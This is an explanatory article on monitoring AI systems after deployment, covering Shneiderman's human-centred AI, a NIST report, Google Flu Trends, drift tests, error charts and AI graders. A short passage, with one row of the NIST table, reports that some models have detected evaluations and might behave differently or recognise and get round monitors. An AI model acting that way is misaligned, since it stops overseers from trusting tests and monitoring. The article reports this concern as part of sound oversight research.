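# Evaluating human-centred AI systems after deployment and using the results to improve them

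## The call to keep evaluating AI systems in use

Human-centred artificial intelligence (HCAI) is an approach to designing AI systems that improve human performance while staying under human control, and to judging those systems by how people fare when using them. Teams that follow this approach keep studying a system in use after its release, and use their findings to decide what to change in the next version. Their evidence comes from input and output statistics, usage logs, surveys, experiments on live products, comparisons between deployed systems, and reports of problems.

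Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Maryland, set out the approach in papers from 2020 onwards and in a 2022 book. Standards bodies are now also working on the wider question of how to monitor AI systems after release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that developers, deployers and outside evaluators agree that monitoring is needed, but that the methods and even the shared vocabulary are at an early stage.

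### What Shneiderman asks of design teams

Engineers have long described automation with a single scale. In Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 version, a person makes every decision at level 1, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. On such a scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaced this scale with separate axes for automation and human control, and argued that designers should usually aim high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the aperture and compensates for shaking hands, but the user can preview the picture and touch the screen to move the focus. Shneiderman allows exceptions, such as airbags, which must fire too quickly for anyone to approve, and pianos, which learners want to play themselves.

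One of Shneiderman's examples, a hospital pump for pain medicine, shows how monitoring can be part of a system's design. A plain drip delivers a fixed amount. A more automated pump could choose doses from sensor readings, but sensors do not register how much pain a patient feels. A pump with a trigger lets patients give themselves doses, with a lock that typically blocks a second dose for six to ten minutes and caps the total over a few hours. His preferred design keeps the trigger and adds machine learning to fit the dose to the patient and the disease. It also adds a control centre where hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps at once, deal with failures, and collect data for the next generation of pumps.

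He makes the same demand more generally, writing that experts in the field where a system works must keep monitoring it "to understand problems and refine the designs". For devices that act too fast for anyone to step in, such as airbags and pacemakers, he asks for "monitoring during usage at scale" in addition to very careful design and extensive testing. A year later, in the essay *Human-Centered AI* in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that activity logs should let people review failures and also "aggregate patterns of performance to allow continual design improvement".

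The call for continued evaluation rests on an argument about knowledge. Shneiderman divides researchers into rationalists, who trust logic, formal rules and clean categories, and empiricists, who expect real settings to contradict them. He counts himself among the empiricists and traces his change of mind to his first teaching job, at a community college. Students there struggled, each in a different way, with things that seemed obvious to him, and he had to understand their struggles before he could help. He later learned experimental methods from the psychologist Richard Mayer and added case studies in which he followed users doing their own work for weeks. On this view, designers need to keep correcting their beliefs about how people will use a system as people and circumstances change.

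One career and a few episodes from the history of science are thin evidence for a claim about the whole of AI, and Shneiderman describes his two camps in broad generalizations. There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that designers' untested beliefs about use can be badly wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system meant to prevent stalls. Shneiderman writes that its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. In *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (2022), a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, Angelique Taylor recounts that in 2018 and 2019 a faulty sensor led the system to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly while the pilots fought it, and 346 people died. The case supports observing pilots before release at least as much as after it.

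### Three layers of practice

*Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) turned the approach into fifteen recommendations for three layers: software teams, the organisations that employ them, and the wider industry. Many, such as better engineering workflows or hiring people with safety training, mainly affect how a company builds a system, while a smaller number take effect after release.

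The main recommendation for teams, whose task is reliability, is an audit trail, a stored record of what the system and its users did, detailed enough to reconstruct an event. Shneiderman's earlier paper adds a continuous review of data quality and bias, because the contexts in which people use a system change. He makes organisations responsible for a culture of safety. They should report failures and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and hold internal review boards to discuss them. At the industry level, independent bodies provide grounds for trust: accounting firms audit AI systems from outside, insurers compensate for failures, and government agencies investigate accidents. His model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, whose findings on crashes the transport industries take seriously. He considers a similar national board for algorithms appealing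 but less realistic than giving existing agencies more capacity to investigate.

None of the fifteen headings mentions monitoring or the study of users after release. Shneiderman (2019) had listed "Continuous improvement & process monitoring" as a separate item in slides from October 2019. His papers still discuss the idea in their text, and Taylor's review of the book gives prominence to continued testing with users and analysis of how a system has succeeded or failed over time. But a team that worked only from the fifteen headings would have good records of failures and might learn much less about ordinary use.

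Shneiderman also defines his three goals by what produces them: reliability comes from sound technical practice, safety from open management, and trustworthiness from independent oversight. These definitions describe how an organisation might reach the goals, but checking whether it has reached them requires definitions based on what happens in use. Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job under real conditions. Safety is how far the system's use avoids harm to users and others. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system, and trustworthiness is whether that willingness is justified.

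A system can have one of these qualities without the others. A pain pump may always deliver exactly the dose its software calculates and still harm a patient for whom the calculation is wrong. The patient may trust the pump throughout. Shneiderman chose the word "trustworthy" over "trusted" because people sometimes trust systems that do not deserve it.

Deployment is when a system enters at least partial working use outside a test setting. Post-deployment monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of the system and its use from then on. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more loosely, for any measurement or information gathering, but they exclude studies of the wider world, such as how quickly AI spreads through an economy.

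### Roots in iterative design

The practice of repeatedly testing and changing a system is much older than HCAI. In *Designing for usability*, Gould and Lewis (1985) gave designers of computer systems three principles: focus on users early and continually, measure how people use the system, and design iteratively. Iterative design meant repeatedly testing and modifying the real system as well as simulations and prototypes. They contrasted this with trying to get a design right the first time and with relying on written guidelines. They also presented data showing that designers did not always find the principles intuitive, and answered designers' reasons for ignoring them. Three years later, *Software Usability Engineering* (1988), an article in the *Digital Technical Journal*, described a working version of the method, in which teams observed and interviewed users at their workplaces while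 delivering the system in evolving versions.

It is unclear how much the principles achieved. In *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles* (2008), Cockton re-examined the published case studies, was not convinced by the role the principles played in them, and argued that the field should move on. HCAI has therefore inherited a method that is widely followed but has a weaker record of demonstrated success than its popularity might suggest.

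AI gives a new reason to keep evaluating systems in use. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, contrasts conventional software, which follows fixed rules and produces predictable output, with AI systems, whose output is probabilistic and depends on context. An AI system can do well on material that resembles its training data and poorly when the statistics of its inputs change. Test results are therefore a less reliable guide to next year's behaviour for an AI system than for an unchanged version of a word processor.

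### Why tests before release are not enough

Rao and colleagues regard testing before release as valuable for assessing a system's capabilities and risks, but limited by its controlled setting. Testers can try only a small part of what people will ask and do, and they may not know who those people will be. One participant in the NIST workshops wanted to know whether a system's users were children, doctors, office staff or people caring for the elderly, since the stakes depend on who they are. The model is also usually one component of a larger product with its own servers, filters and connected tools, and a test of the model alone would miss faults that can arise when these parts are combined.

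Most current AI systems can also respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so one good answer does not show that a system will answer well every time. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain kind of request once in 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the probability that 1,000 test runs produce no dangerous answers is (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 90 per cent. A million real requests of the same kind would produce about 100 dangerous answers. Larger test sets reduce the problem, but a popular product soon receives more requests than any test set contains.

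A newer difficulty is that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. Rao and colleagues say this raises the suspicion that such models behave differently in tests and in deployment, but they do not claim that the models do, or say by how much. Monitoring does not remove the difficulty, because a model that can recognise a test might also recognise a monitor. The NIST report lists this sort of deceptive behaviour among the obstacles to monitoring for security. However, requests from ordinary users give a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

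Conditions also change after release, and Google Flu Trends, a case that Shneiderman cites in both his 2020 paper and his 2021 essay, shows how a careful test can miss this. Google launched the service in November 2008 to estimate, almost in real time, what share of visits to American doctors were for influenza-like illness. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a team from Google and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), explained the method. Engineers counted 50 million of the most common search queries week by week and selected a set whose counts had moved with the CDC's figures. They then fitted a straight-line relation on a log-odds scale:

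log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, q is the share of searches that belong to the selected set, and a and b are constants the engineers estimated from past seasons. They left one flu season out of the fitting to test the model. It matched that season about as well as the others, which suggested it had not merely memorised its data.

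All the data came from years with ordinary seasonal flu. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that until an unusual outbreak happened, nobody could test whether people would search in the same way during one. The H1N1 "swine flu" pandemic began in the spring of 2009. The correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC's figures (where 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect step) fell from 0.906 before the pandemic to 0.290 from March to August 2009.

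The choice of measure also mattered. Over the whole pandemic period, March to December, the correlation was 0.912 because the larger autumn wave dominated the calculation. An evaluator who looked only at that figure would have seen nothing wrong. Correlation also does not show whether estimates that follow the right pattern are too high or too low overall. The model's estimates were too low during the pandemic, and its typical error (the root mean square error) was three times what it had been before.

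Cook and colleagues could detect all this because they had ground truth, also called a label, which is the correct answer or real outcome against which an evaluator checks an output. For Flu Trends, the ground truth was the CDC's record of doctor visits, which had its own flaws. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, note that some clinics report late, so the figure for a given week is final two to three weeks afterwards at the earliest. The record also counts visits rather than infections, so it shifts when worried people go to the doctor sooner, as some evidence suggests they did in the first weeks of the pandemic. Many newer systems are harder to check. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of a lack of good ground-truth data, and evaluators often have no reliable reference for judging whether a language model's answer is correct.

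### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues wrote their report at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mainly to record the difficulties that practitioners face. To organise these difficulties, the team first categorised what people monitor. It began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, partly informed by groupings that three language models proposed from the papers' abstracts. In April and May 2025 it held three workshops: one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 participants, who devised their own categories before they saw NIST's draft. The team arrived at six categories after two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme and the literature review grew to 87 papers.

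| Category | Question | Example of a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | How can a team tell when a model has gone stale? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | How long is it out of action during particular tasks? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? | How well do people and the AI perform jointly over time? |
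| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Is the model trying to get round the monitoring? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant laws and rules? | Does use stay within the acceptable-use policy? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Which side effects of use go unnoticed? |

Rao and colleagues accept that the categories overlap. The categories also do not correspond exactly to reliability, safety and trust. Reliability belongs mostly to the first two. Safety has no category of its own, since harm can come from an attack, a misleading display or small effects across a large population. Questions about trust fall mainly under human factors, the category closest to Shneiderman's concerns.

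The NIST team also suspects that human factors is the most neglected area. It took up a greater share of workshop participants' remarks than of the papers' content, and it produced a wider range of difficulties than any other category. Both participants and papers described a poor understanding of who users are, what they intend, and how they change their behaviour as they get used to a system. Rao and colleagues say only that the pattern "could signal" that the area is relatively underexplored. Their caution is justified because counts of remarks depend on who came to the workshops, and the papers were found largely by following citations outward from a few starting works on monitoring, which could easily miss studies of users published under other names. The report quotes a warning that relevant research may exist under a different framing.

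### The improvement cycle

Measurements taken after release improve a system only if somebody acts on them. A team does this in five steps. It observes what the system and its users do, measures the results against ground truth or another standard, diagnoses the cause of any shortfall, and changes the system, its interface or the way people work with it. Then it checks again, because the change may have failed or worked only for a while.

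Google went through all five with Flu Trends. The service already produced weekly estimates, and comparing them with the CDC's figures showed that they matched poorly during the first wave of the pandemic, in the spring and summer of 2009. To find the cause, Cook and colleagues rebuilt the estimates from one type of query at a time. Searches for "symptoms of flu" had still followed the illness closely, but searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia had not kept up with it. These complications made up 48 per cent of the search volume in the original model, so when people searched for them less, the estimate fell. In September 2009 Google released a new version, fitted to data that included the first months of the pandemic. Complications now accounted for 17 per cent of the volume, and symptoms of flu itself for 69 per cent, up from 8.

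The new version reached a correlation of 0.945 on the first wave of the pandemic, but this proves little because the engineers had fitted it to those months. Its correlation of 0.985 on the second wave, most of which came after the fitting, is better evidence that the repair worked. Cook and colleagues wrote that annual updates would continue, but Kandula and Shaman's history of the service lists no further revision until August 2013. By then the estimates had failed again. They were far too high around the peak of the 2012–13 season, and their mean squared error for that season was 5.847, against 0.175 for the CDC's own provisional figures. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015 without giving a reason. Shneiderman attributes the closure to embarrassment over the failures.

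Kandula and Shaman also worked out what more frequent checking could have achieved. Their correction adjusted each new estimate using the previous three weeks of CDC figures and Flu Trends estimates, and it used only numbers that would have been available at the time. It reduced the error by 80 per cent in 2012–13 and by 44 per cent over the other seasons they studied, which made the corrected estimates more accurate than the CDC's provisional figures.

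## Statistical monitoring of inputs, outputs and errors

Many teams have their system's inputs and outputs but no outside record to check the outputs against, like the CDC figures that revealed the failures of Flu Trends. They can often pay someone to find the correct answers for a small sample of cases. Changes in inputs and outputs are easy to measure, but they don't show whether the system has become less reliable. To find that out, a team has to compare outputs with correct answers and count the errors.

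### How drift makes a model wrong

Let x be an input, such as a patient's record, and y the correct answer, such as whether the patient is ill. P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) how probable each answer is for a given input. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) call a change in P(x) alone covariate shift and a change in P(y|x) alone concept drift.

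Suppose a model gives every patient's true probability of illness. If the hospital starts to see older patients, P(x) changes, but the model's probabilities are still correct. If a vaccine halves the risk for the same kinds of patients, P(y|x) changes, and the model's probabilities for them are wrong. A model that answers only yes or no can still be right after a small change in P(y|x), because its answer becomes wrong only when the other answer becomes more likely.

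A change in P(x) can still raise the number of errors, because the overall error rate is an average over the inputs that arrive:

overall error = Σ P(x) × (error rate on x)

If a model errs on 2% of patients under 65 and 10% of older patients, and 80% of patients are under 65, its overall error rate is 3.6%. If the share of patients under 65 falls to 50%, the overall rate rises to 6%, although the model is as accurate for each age group as before. A shift towards younger patients would lower the overall rate.

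Dolin and colleagues also describe label shift, in which one answer becomes more common while the cases with that answer look the same as before. Their example is seasonal flu. A given cough is more likely to be flu in January than in July, so label shift usually alters P(y|x) as well. Real changes often combine all of these shifts, as the 2009 pandemic did for Flu Trends.

### Detecting a change in the inputs

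A two-sample test compares a reference sample, from a period when the system worked well, with a recent one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as a patient's age:

D = the largest value, over all v, of |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|

F_ref(v) is the share of the reference sample at or below the value v, F_new(v) is the same share in the new sample, and D is the largest gap between the two. If 40% of the earlier patients and 52% of the recent ones were aged 50 or under, and the gap is no larger at any other age, D is 0.12. For two samples of n cases each, a team that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm raises an alarm when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This limit is 0.086 for samples of 500, 0.030 for samples of 4,000 and 0.006 for samples of 100,000. A small clinic may therefore miss a large change, while a team monitoring a popular product will get alarms over changes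 too small to matter.

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes applying the test to a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The researchers used a second model to estimate the probability that each image had drifted, then compared the probabilities for old and new images. When the images had not changed, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone) was 0.41. When they introduced images from another manufacturer's equipment, it fell below 0.001. Accuracy also fell with each change they tried, so the test gave a useful warning in this case.

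Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm is run once a week for a year on independent samples in which nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93% (1 − 0.95^52). A team that tests 50 inputs separately every week should expect two or three false alarms a week. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but a stricter limit makes real changes harder to detect. Dolin and colleagues point to newer methods that instead control the share of false alarms among all alarms as the tests accumulate.

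### When an alarm means harm

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients, taken in an Ontario hospital system from 2016 to 2020. They used a classifier to check each image for 14 conditions and tracked its accuracy against labels. They also built three monitors that needed no labels. All three compared recent data with earlier data using maximum mean discrepancy, a two-sample test that can handle many numbers at once. The first monitor used the images, each compressed to 512 numbers, the second used the classifier's 14 outputs, and the third used both.

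The arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020 provided a natural experiment. X-rays began to show a pattern that had been uncommon, and people with other illnesses stayed away from hospital. The combined monitor detected the change, though with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC barely moved. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with a condition above a random image without it.)

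Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for drift. Their drift alarm sounded while measured accuracy held steady, so a hospital could equally conclude that detecting drift is a poor way to tell whether accuracy has fallen. The evidence that accuracy held steady is imperfect, though. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and none of the 14 labels was COVID-19, so a failure to recognise the new disease could not count as an error. The team also ran its drift test repeatedly without correcting the p-values for multiple testing.

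Further experiments showed that the monitors were more sensitive to some changes than others. The researchers took samples of 4,000 images and replaced a growing share of the recent sample with images from one type of patient. The combined monitor detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the sample, but for patients over 65 the share had to reach 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. Sample size also mattered. When the researchers added men, the monitor needed a 40% increase to detect the change with 4,000 images. With 500 images it never came close to detecting it, yet a small provider may need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

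Kore and colleagues' best argument for monitoring inputs is that the labelled cases used to check accuracy may no longer represent the patients. Suppose a team checks accuracy each month on 90 men and 10 women, which was once the hospital's mix of patients, and the model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women. The measured error rate is about 9%. If 90% of the hospital's patients are later women, the true rate is almost 19%, but the team still measures about 9% until somebody notices that the patients have changed. Automatic labelling can fail in a similar way, because a change in the patients or their notes may also cause the labelling software to make errors.

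Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed in a controlled experiment that a monitor can detect a change that does no harm. In two public chest X-ray classifiers, they altered the internal numbers that represent each image, but only in directions that don't affect the final layer's output. All 18 outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor on the internal representation still raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the five outputs under study raised none.

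The team then applied 30 ordinary distortions, such as blur, rotation and changes in brightness. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. To see which signals tracked harm, the researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and the actual outcome (1 or 0). The average shift in the model's probabilities best predicted the damage to this score, with about half the error of guessing the average damage. The representation monitor was better at predicting the damage to AUROC.

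Both classifiers fell short of the quality standard the researchers had set in advance, and blurring an image by computer differs from a real change in a hospital. But two better classifiers gave the same result on the harmless alterations, so the central finding is hard to dismiss. An input alarm is a good reason to label some recent cases, but it is not enough to justify retraining or withdrawing a model without those labels.

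### Counting errors as they accumulate

A team with labels can monitor errors directly, but one week's sample is often too small to reliably detect a rise in the error rate. Suppose a system normally errs in 5% of cases, the team wants to catch a rise to 8%, and people label 200 random cases a week. A test on a single week's labels, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would raise an alarm at 16 or more errors. It would miss a rise to 8% nearly half the time.

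A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one case to the next. The score starts at zero and changes with every labelled case:

new score = max(0, old score + w)

Each weight w is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at an error rate of 8% divided by its probability at 5%. For an error, w = ln(0.08/0.05) = 0.470. For a correct answer, w = ln(0.92/0.95) = −0.032, so about 15 correct answers cancel one error. The team raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen level, here 4.

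While the error rate is 5%, the score tends to fall by 0.007 per case, and the floor at zero holds it there. At 8% it tends to rise:

0.08 × 0.470 − 0.92 × 0.032 = 0.0081 per case

Dividing 4 by this figure (before rounding) gives about 495 cases, or two and a half weeks. The true average is a little shorter, because the score cannot fall below its floor during a run of correct answers. False alarms occur about every 8,000 cases, or roughly once every nine months. If the team lowered the alarm level to 3, it would detect the rise about a quarter sooner but have roughly three times as many false alarms.

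The same chart works badly for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of users supplies ten of the 200 labelled cases each week, so a chart for that group alone needs about 50 weeks to detect the same rise. The overall chart does not help, because if errors rise to 8% in this group and stay at 5% for everyone else, the overall rate is only 5.15% and the score still tends to fall. The group's error rate would have to reach about 33% before the overall score tended to rise, so a team that watched only the overall chart could miss a smaller rise for years.

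The most direct way to speed up detection is to label more cases from the small group. With 50 a week instead of ten, detection takes about ten weeks, and the team can weight the results so that the extra cases don't distort the overall average. But the team has to know in advance which groups to watch, and every additional chart adds false alarms.

### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues want tests of this kind to become standard in medical AI, where they find that monitoring is manual, sporadic and reactive. They argue that patients may already have suffered by the time clinicians notice a decline. A statistically valid test has a known rate of false alarms and a known rate of missing a real change of a given size. A hospital or regulator can inspect those rates before relying on the test.

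Their scheme has two stages. A team first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a margin τ:

H0: M_before − M_after ≤ τ  against  H1: M_before − M_after > τ

M is a performance measure such as accuracy, H0 is the assumption that the test may reject, and clinicians set τ at the smallest fall that would matter to patients. This margin stops a large sample from making a trivial fall count, such as one from 95.0% to 94.9%. The scheme also marks each prediction as right or wrong and tests whether the errors have moved to different kinds of patients, which can reveal harm even when overall accuracy stays the same.

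Labels are scarce, so Dolin and colleagues look for ways to need fewer of them. A team can choose to label the cases the model is least certain about, where errors are more likely. It can also replace a slow outcome with an earlier one, such as readmission to hospital within 30 days instead of 90. These substitutes can become less accurate over time, so they need monitoring too.

One alternative to the proposal is a model that updates itself continually as new data arrive, but it would need frequent labels, could learn from noise, and would leave no fixed version for a regulator to examine. These drawbacks are a fair argument for keeping a separate test, but they do not establish that formal tests protect patients. Dolin and colleagues offer a position paper with open problems, not a trial. Their tests assume that cases within each period are independent, an assumption that fails in an outbreak.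 The test for concept drift also assumes that the inputs have stayed the same. Their decision rule is to "accept" H0 when the evidence against it falls short, but a test with few labels can easily miss a real decline.

A hospital that labels cases only after an input alarm also risks missing the kind of drift that makes a model wrong. Kore and colleagues' monitors missed quite large changes in small samples, and a test of inputs alone cannot detect a change in P(y|x). Labelling a small random sample of cases, whether or not there is an alarm, guards against this risk.

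### Late and missing answers

Some correct answers are not known until long after the system produces its output. If the outcome is whether a patient returns to hospital within 90 days, the CUSUM chart needs its two and a half weeks of cases plus the 90 days, so an alarm comes more than 15 weeks after the error rate rises. The system keeps making the same mistakes during that time. Teams monitor outputs while they wait because outputs are available immediately.

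In other cases, the correct answer never becomes known. A bank does not learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, and a warning that leads a doctor to treat a patient may prevent the outcome it predicted. Using a system can therefore change the data available for evaluating it. Rao and colleagues list how often to check, and how much of the checking to automate, among the unsettled questions.

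Generative systems are also difficult to monitor because a summary or a piece of advice may have no single correct version to compare it with. A team can instead have people grade a random sample of answers. If 80% of answers are acceptable, a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about ±5.5 percentage points, so the team could detect a sharp drop in quality but not a gradual decline.

### AI graders and their errors

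Many teams use a second language model to grade a chatbot's answers, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. It is cheap enough to apply to thousands of answers a day, but the grader makes systematic mistakes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites evidence that AI graders favour longer and more confident answers. If a new version of the chatbot writes longer answers, its grades may therefore rise even if the answers are no better.

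Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the arithmetic. Let θ be the true share of acceptable answers, q₁ the share of acceptable answers that the grader passes, and q₀ the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. The share that the grader passes overall is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

A team that relies on an imperfect grader's raw grades can underestimate a decline in quality. For example, a grader might pass 95% of acceptable answers and wrongly pass 30% of unacceptable ones. When 80% of answers are acceptable, it passes 82%, which is close to the true figure. When only 70% are acceptable, it passes 75.5%, so a ten-point drop in quality appears as a drop of 6.5 points.

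Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the grader with a small set of human grades. The AI grades a large sample of answers, and both the AI and people grade a small random sample. The estimate is

θ̂ = (average AI grade in the large sample) − (average of AI grade minus human grade in the small sample)

In the example, the small sample would show that the AI's grades are about two points too high, so the team would subtract two points from 82%. The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the AI grades poorly, though poor grading makes it less precise. Adding 10,000 AI grades to 200 human ones reduces the margin of error from 5.5 points to about 4.4, which would otherwise take about 310 human grades. The team therefore needs fewer human grades, but still needs some. A refinement called PPI++ gives the AI grades less weight when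 they are less informative.

An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the equation for θ using estimates of q₀ and q₁ from the human-graded sample:

θ̂ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples the Rogan–Gladen formula is always less precise than prediction-powered inference. In the example its margin is about 6.1 points, wider than with the human grades alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the formula has one advantage for monitoring. Its estimate stays correct when the mix of answers has changed since people graded their sample, provided that the grader still passes the same shares of good and bad answers. If quality drops to 70% and the team keeps subtracting two points, it will report 73.5%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 70%. If new topics or a new style of writing have changed the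 shares that the grader passes, both estimates will be wrong, and the team can discover this only by having people grade new answers.

In simulations, Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw AI grades produced too many false findings. Researchers commonly defend raw grades by reporting that they agree well with human ones, but for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a real AI grader that had shown "substantial agreement" with people led to a highly significant but false result. Arawjo's software applies the correction automatically and reports no statistics from fewer than 15 human grades. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a grader worth using if the squared correlation between its grades and human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The grader in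 the demonstration would score about 0.46.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the correction beyond simple averages to search results, where people judge single documents but the quality measure applies to a whole query. It also reports a check against a live experiment on a working product. None of these methods can be more accurate than the human grades they start from, so if the people who grade medical advice miss a dangerous error, the corrected estimate won't reflect it either.

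### Hurricane forecasts, where the answers arrive

Unlike the outputs of most deployed systems, hurricane forecasts can be checked within days against what happened. Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the storm's position and strength for up to five days ahead. After the season, the centre scores every forecast against the "best track", a smoothed record of each storm that analysts prepare afterwards. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers 240 official forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The average error in position grew from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours ahead to 162 at five days.

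The centre also measures skill, which compares a forecast with a simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline forecast for a storm's path uses only the storm's recent movement and the behaviour of past storms, without data on the current atmosphere. A similar baseline exists for strength. The errors of these baselines show how difficult a season was to forecast. In 2025, Atlantic storms' strength was unusually hard to predict. The official errors were 40 to 50% above their five-year average at longer range, but the baseline's errors were up to 90% above average, and the forecasters' skill was close to its record. The official errors alone would suggest that forecasters had got worse. A team with a deployed model could make the same comparison by running a simple, fixed rule on the same cases. If the model and the rule both make more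 errors than usual, harder inputs are a likely cause. The comparison is rough, and Cangialosi and colleagues trust it more for a season than for a single storm.

Routine scoring lets forecasters judge a new AI model on its record. In 2025, the first season in which the centre used AI models in its operations, Google DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official Atlantic forecasts of storms' paths up to three days ahead. The comparison covered the same cases for each, so leaving out hard cases could not improve a model's score. AFP reported in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that the centre had since added the model to some of the combined forecasts its staff consult. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported mid-season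 that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's forecasts of storms' paths were better than the official ones by as much as 30% at five days.

Scoring the European weather centre's AI model on the storms of 2025 also revealed a fault that its developers could then correct. The model predicted the storms' paths well but badly underestimated their strength, doing worse than a forecast based on past averages. In August 2026 the developers added a correction to the model's output, which cut the error in strength on the 2025 storms to about a third of its previous size. Lowry is rightly cautious about this result, since a correction that works on past storms may not work on new ones. The correction also did not yet cover the sets of forecasts that professionals prefer.

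Even good scores leave out things that matter to users. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average error, but its predicted path jumped around between runs, while the official forecast moved steadily east. People deciding whether to evacuate need a forecast that does not reverse itself every six hours, so the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts consistent.

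### How well tested the monitors are

We know much less about how well monitors for other AI systems work than about the performance of forecasting models, which have been scored for decades. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 of them academic and 57 from outside academic publishing, mostly the websites of monitoring tools. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation of it, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use.

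The count partly reflects the reviewers' decision to include product websites, where one would not expect to find careful trials. However, they included only methods that practitioners had built or used, or that had evidence of real deployment, and these should have been the most likely to be tested live. The gap is widest for generative AI, where most of the material comes from vendors. Naveed and colleagues also found that software does most of the data collection and alerting, while people still do much of the work of choosing what to monitor, finding the cause of a problem and deciding how to respond. No source covered a whole system from its incoming data to its effects on users.

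## Records of how people use the system

Many deployed systems already keep logs, which are automatic records of requests, responses and clicks. Unlike an error rate, which measures only how often the system is wrong, logs show who was using it, what they wanted, and where they got stuck. A team can examine a single event closely to find out what went wrong, or combine thousands of events to learn how people generally use the product.

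### A flight recorder for AI

Shneiderman models detailed records on the flight data recorders of civil aviation, which investigators use to work out why an aircraft crashed. In Issues in Science and Technology, he proposed putting the equivalent "in every robot". One of his examples is a Tesla that drove into a white truck because its software could not distinguish the truck from the sky. He argues that standard machine learning methods learn too little from exceptional events like this, and that studying hundreds of them would make cars safer sooner.

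To reconstruct an event, an investigator needs at least six kinds of information from the audit trail.

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Input | The fault may lie in the data, including earlier messages or attached documents |
| Output | Running the model again may produce a different answer |
| Model version | A fault may have begun, or ended, with an update |
| What the user saw | The screen may shorten, delay or hide the output |
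| What the user did | The user may have followed, changed or ignored the output |
| Outcome | Without it, nobody knows whether the output was right |

A record has to identify the system's version more specifically than by product name. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, note that ChatGPT has run on a series of models since 2022. Its maker, OpenAI, also occasionally updates a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the standing instructions that accompany every request. The record of a user's input also has to include any earlier messages needed to understand it. In one of the study's examples, a user's whole message is "10 more", which makes sense only after an earlier request for things to do with teenagers.

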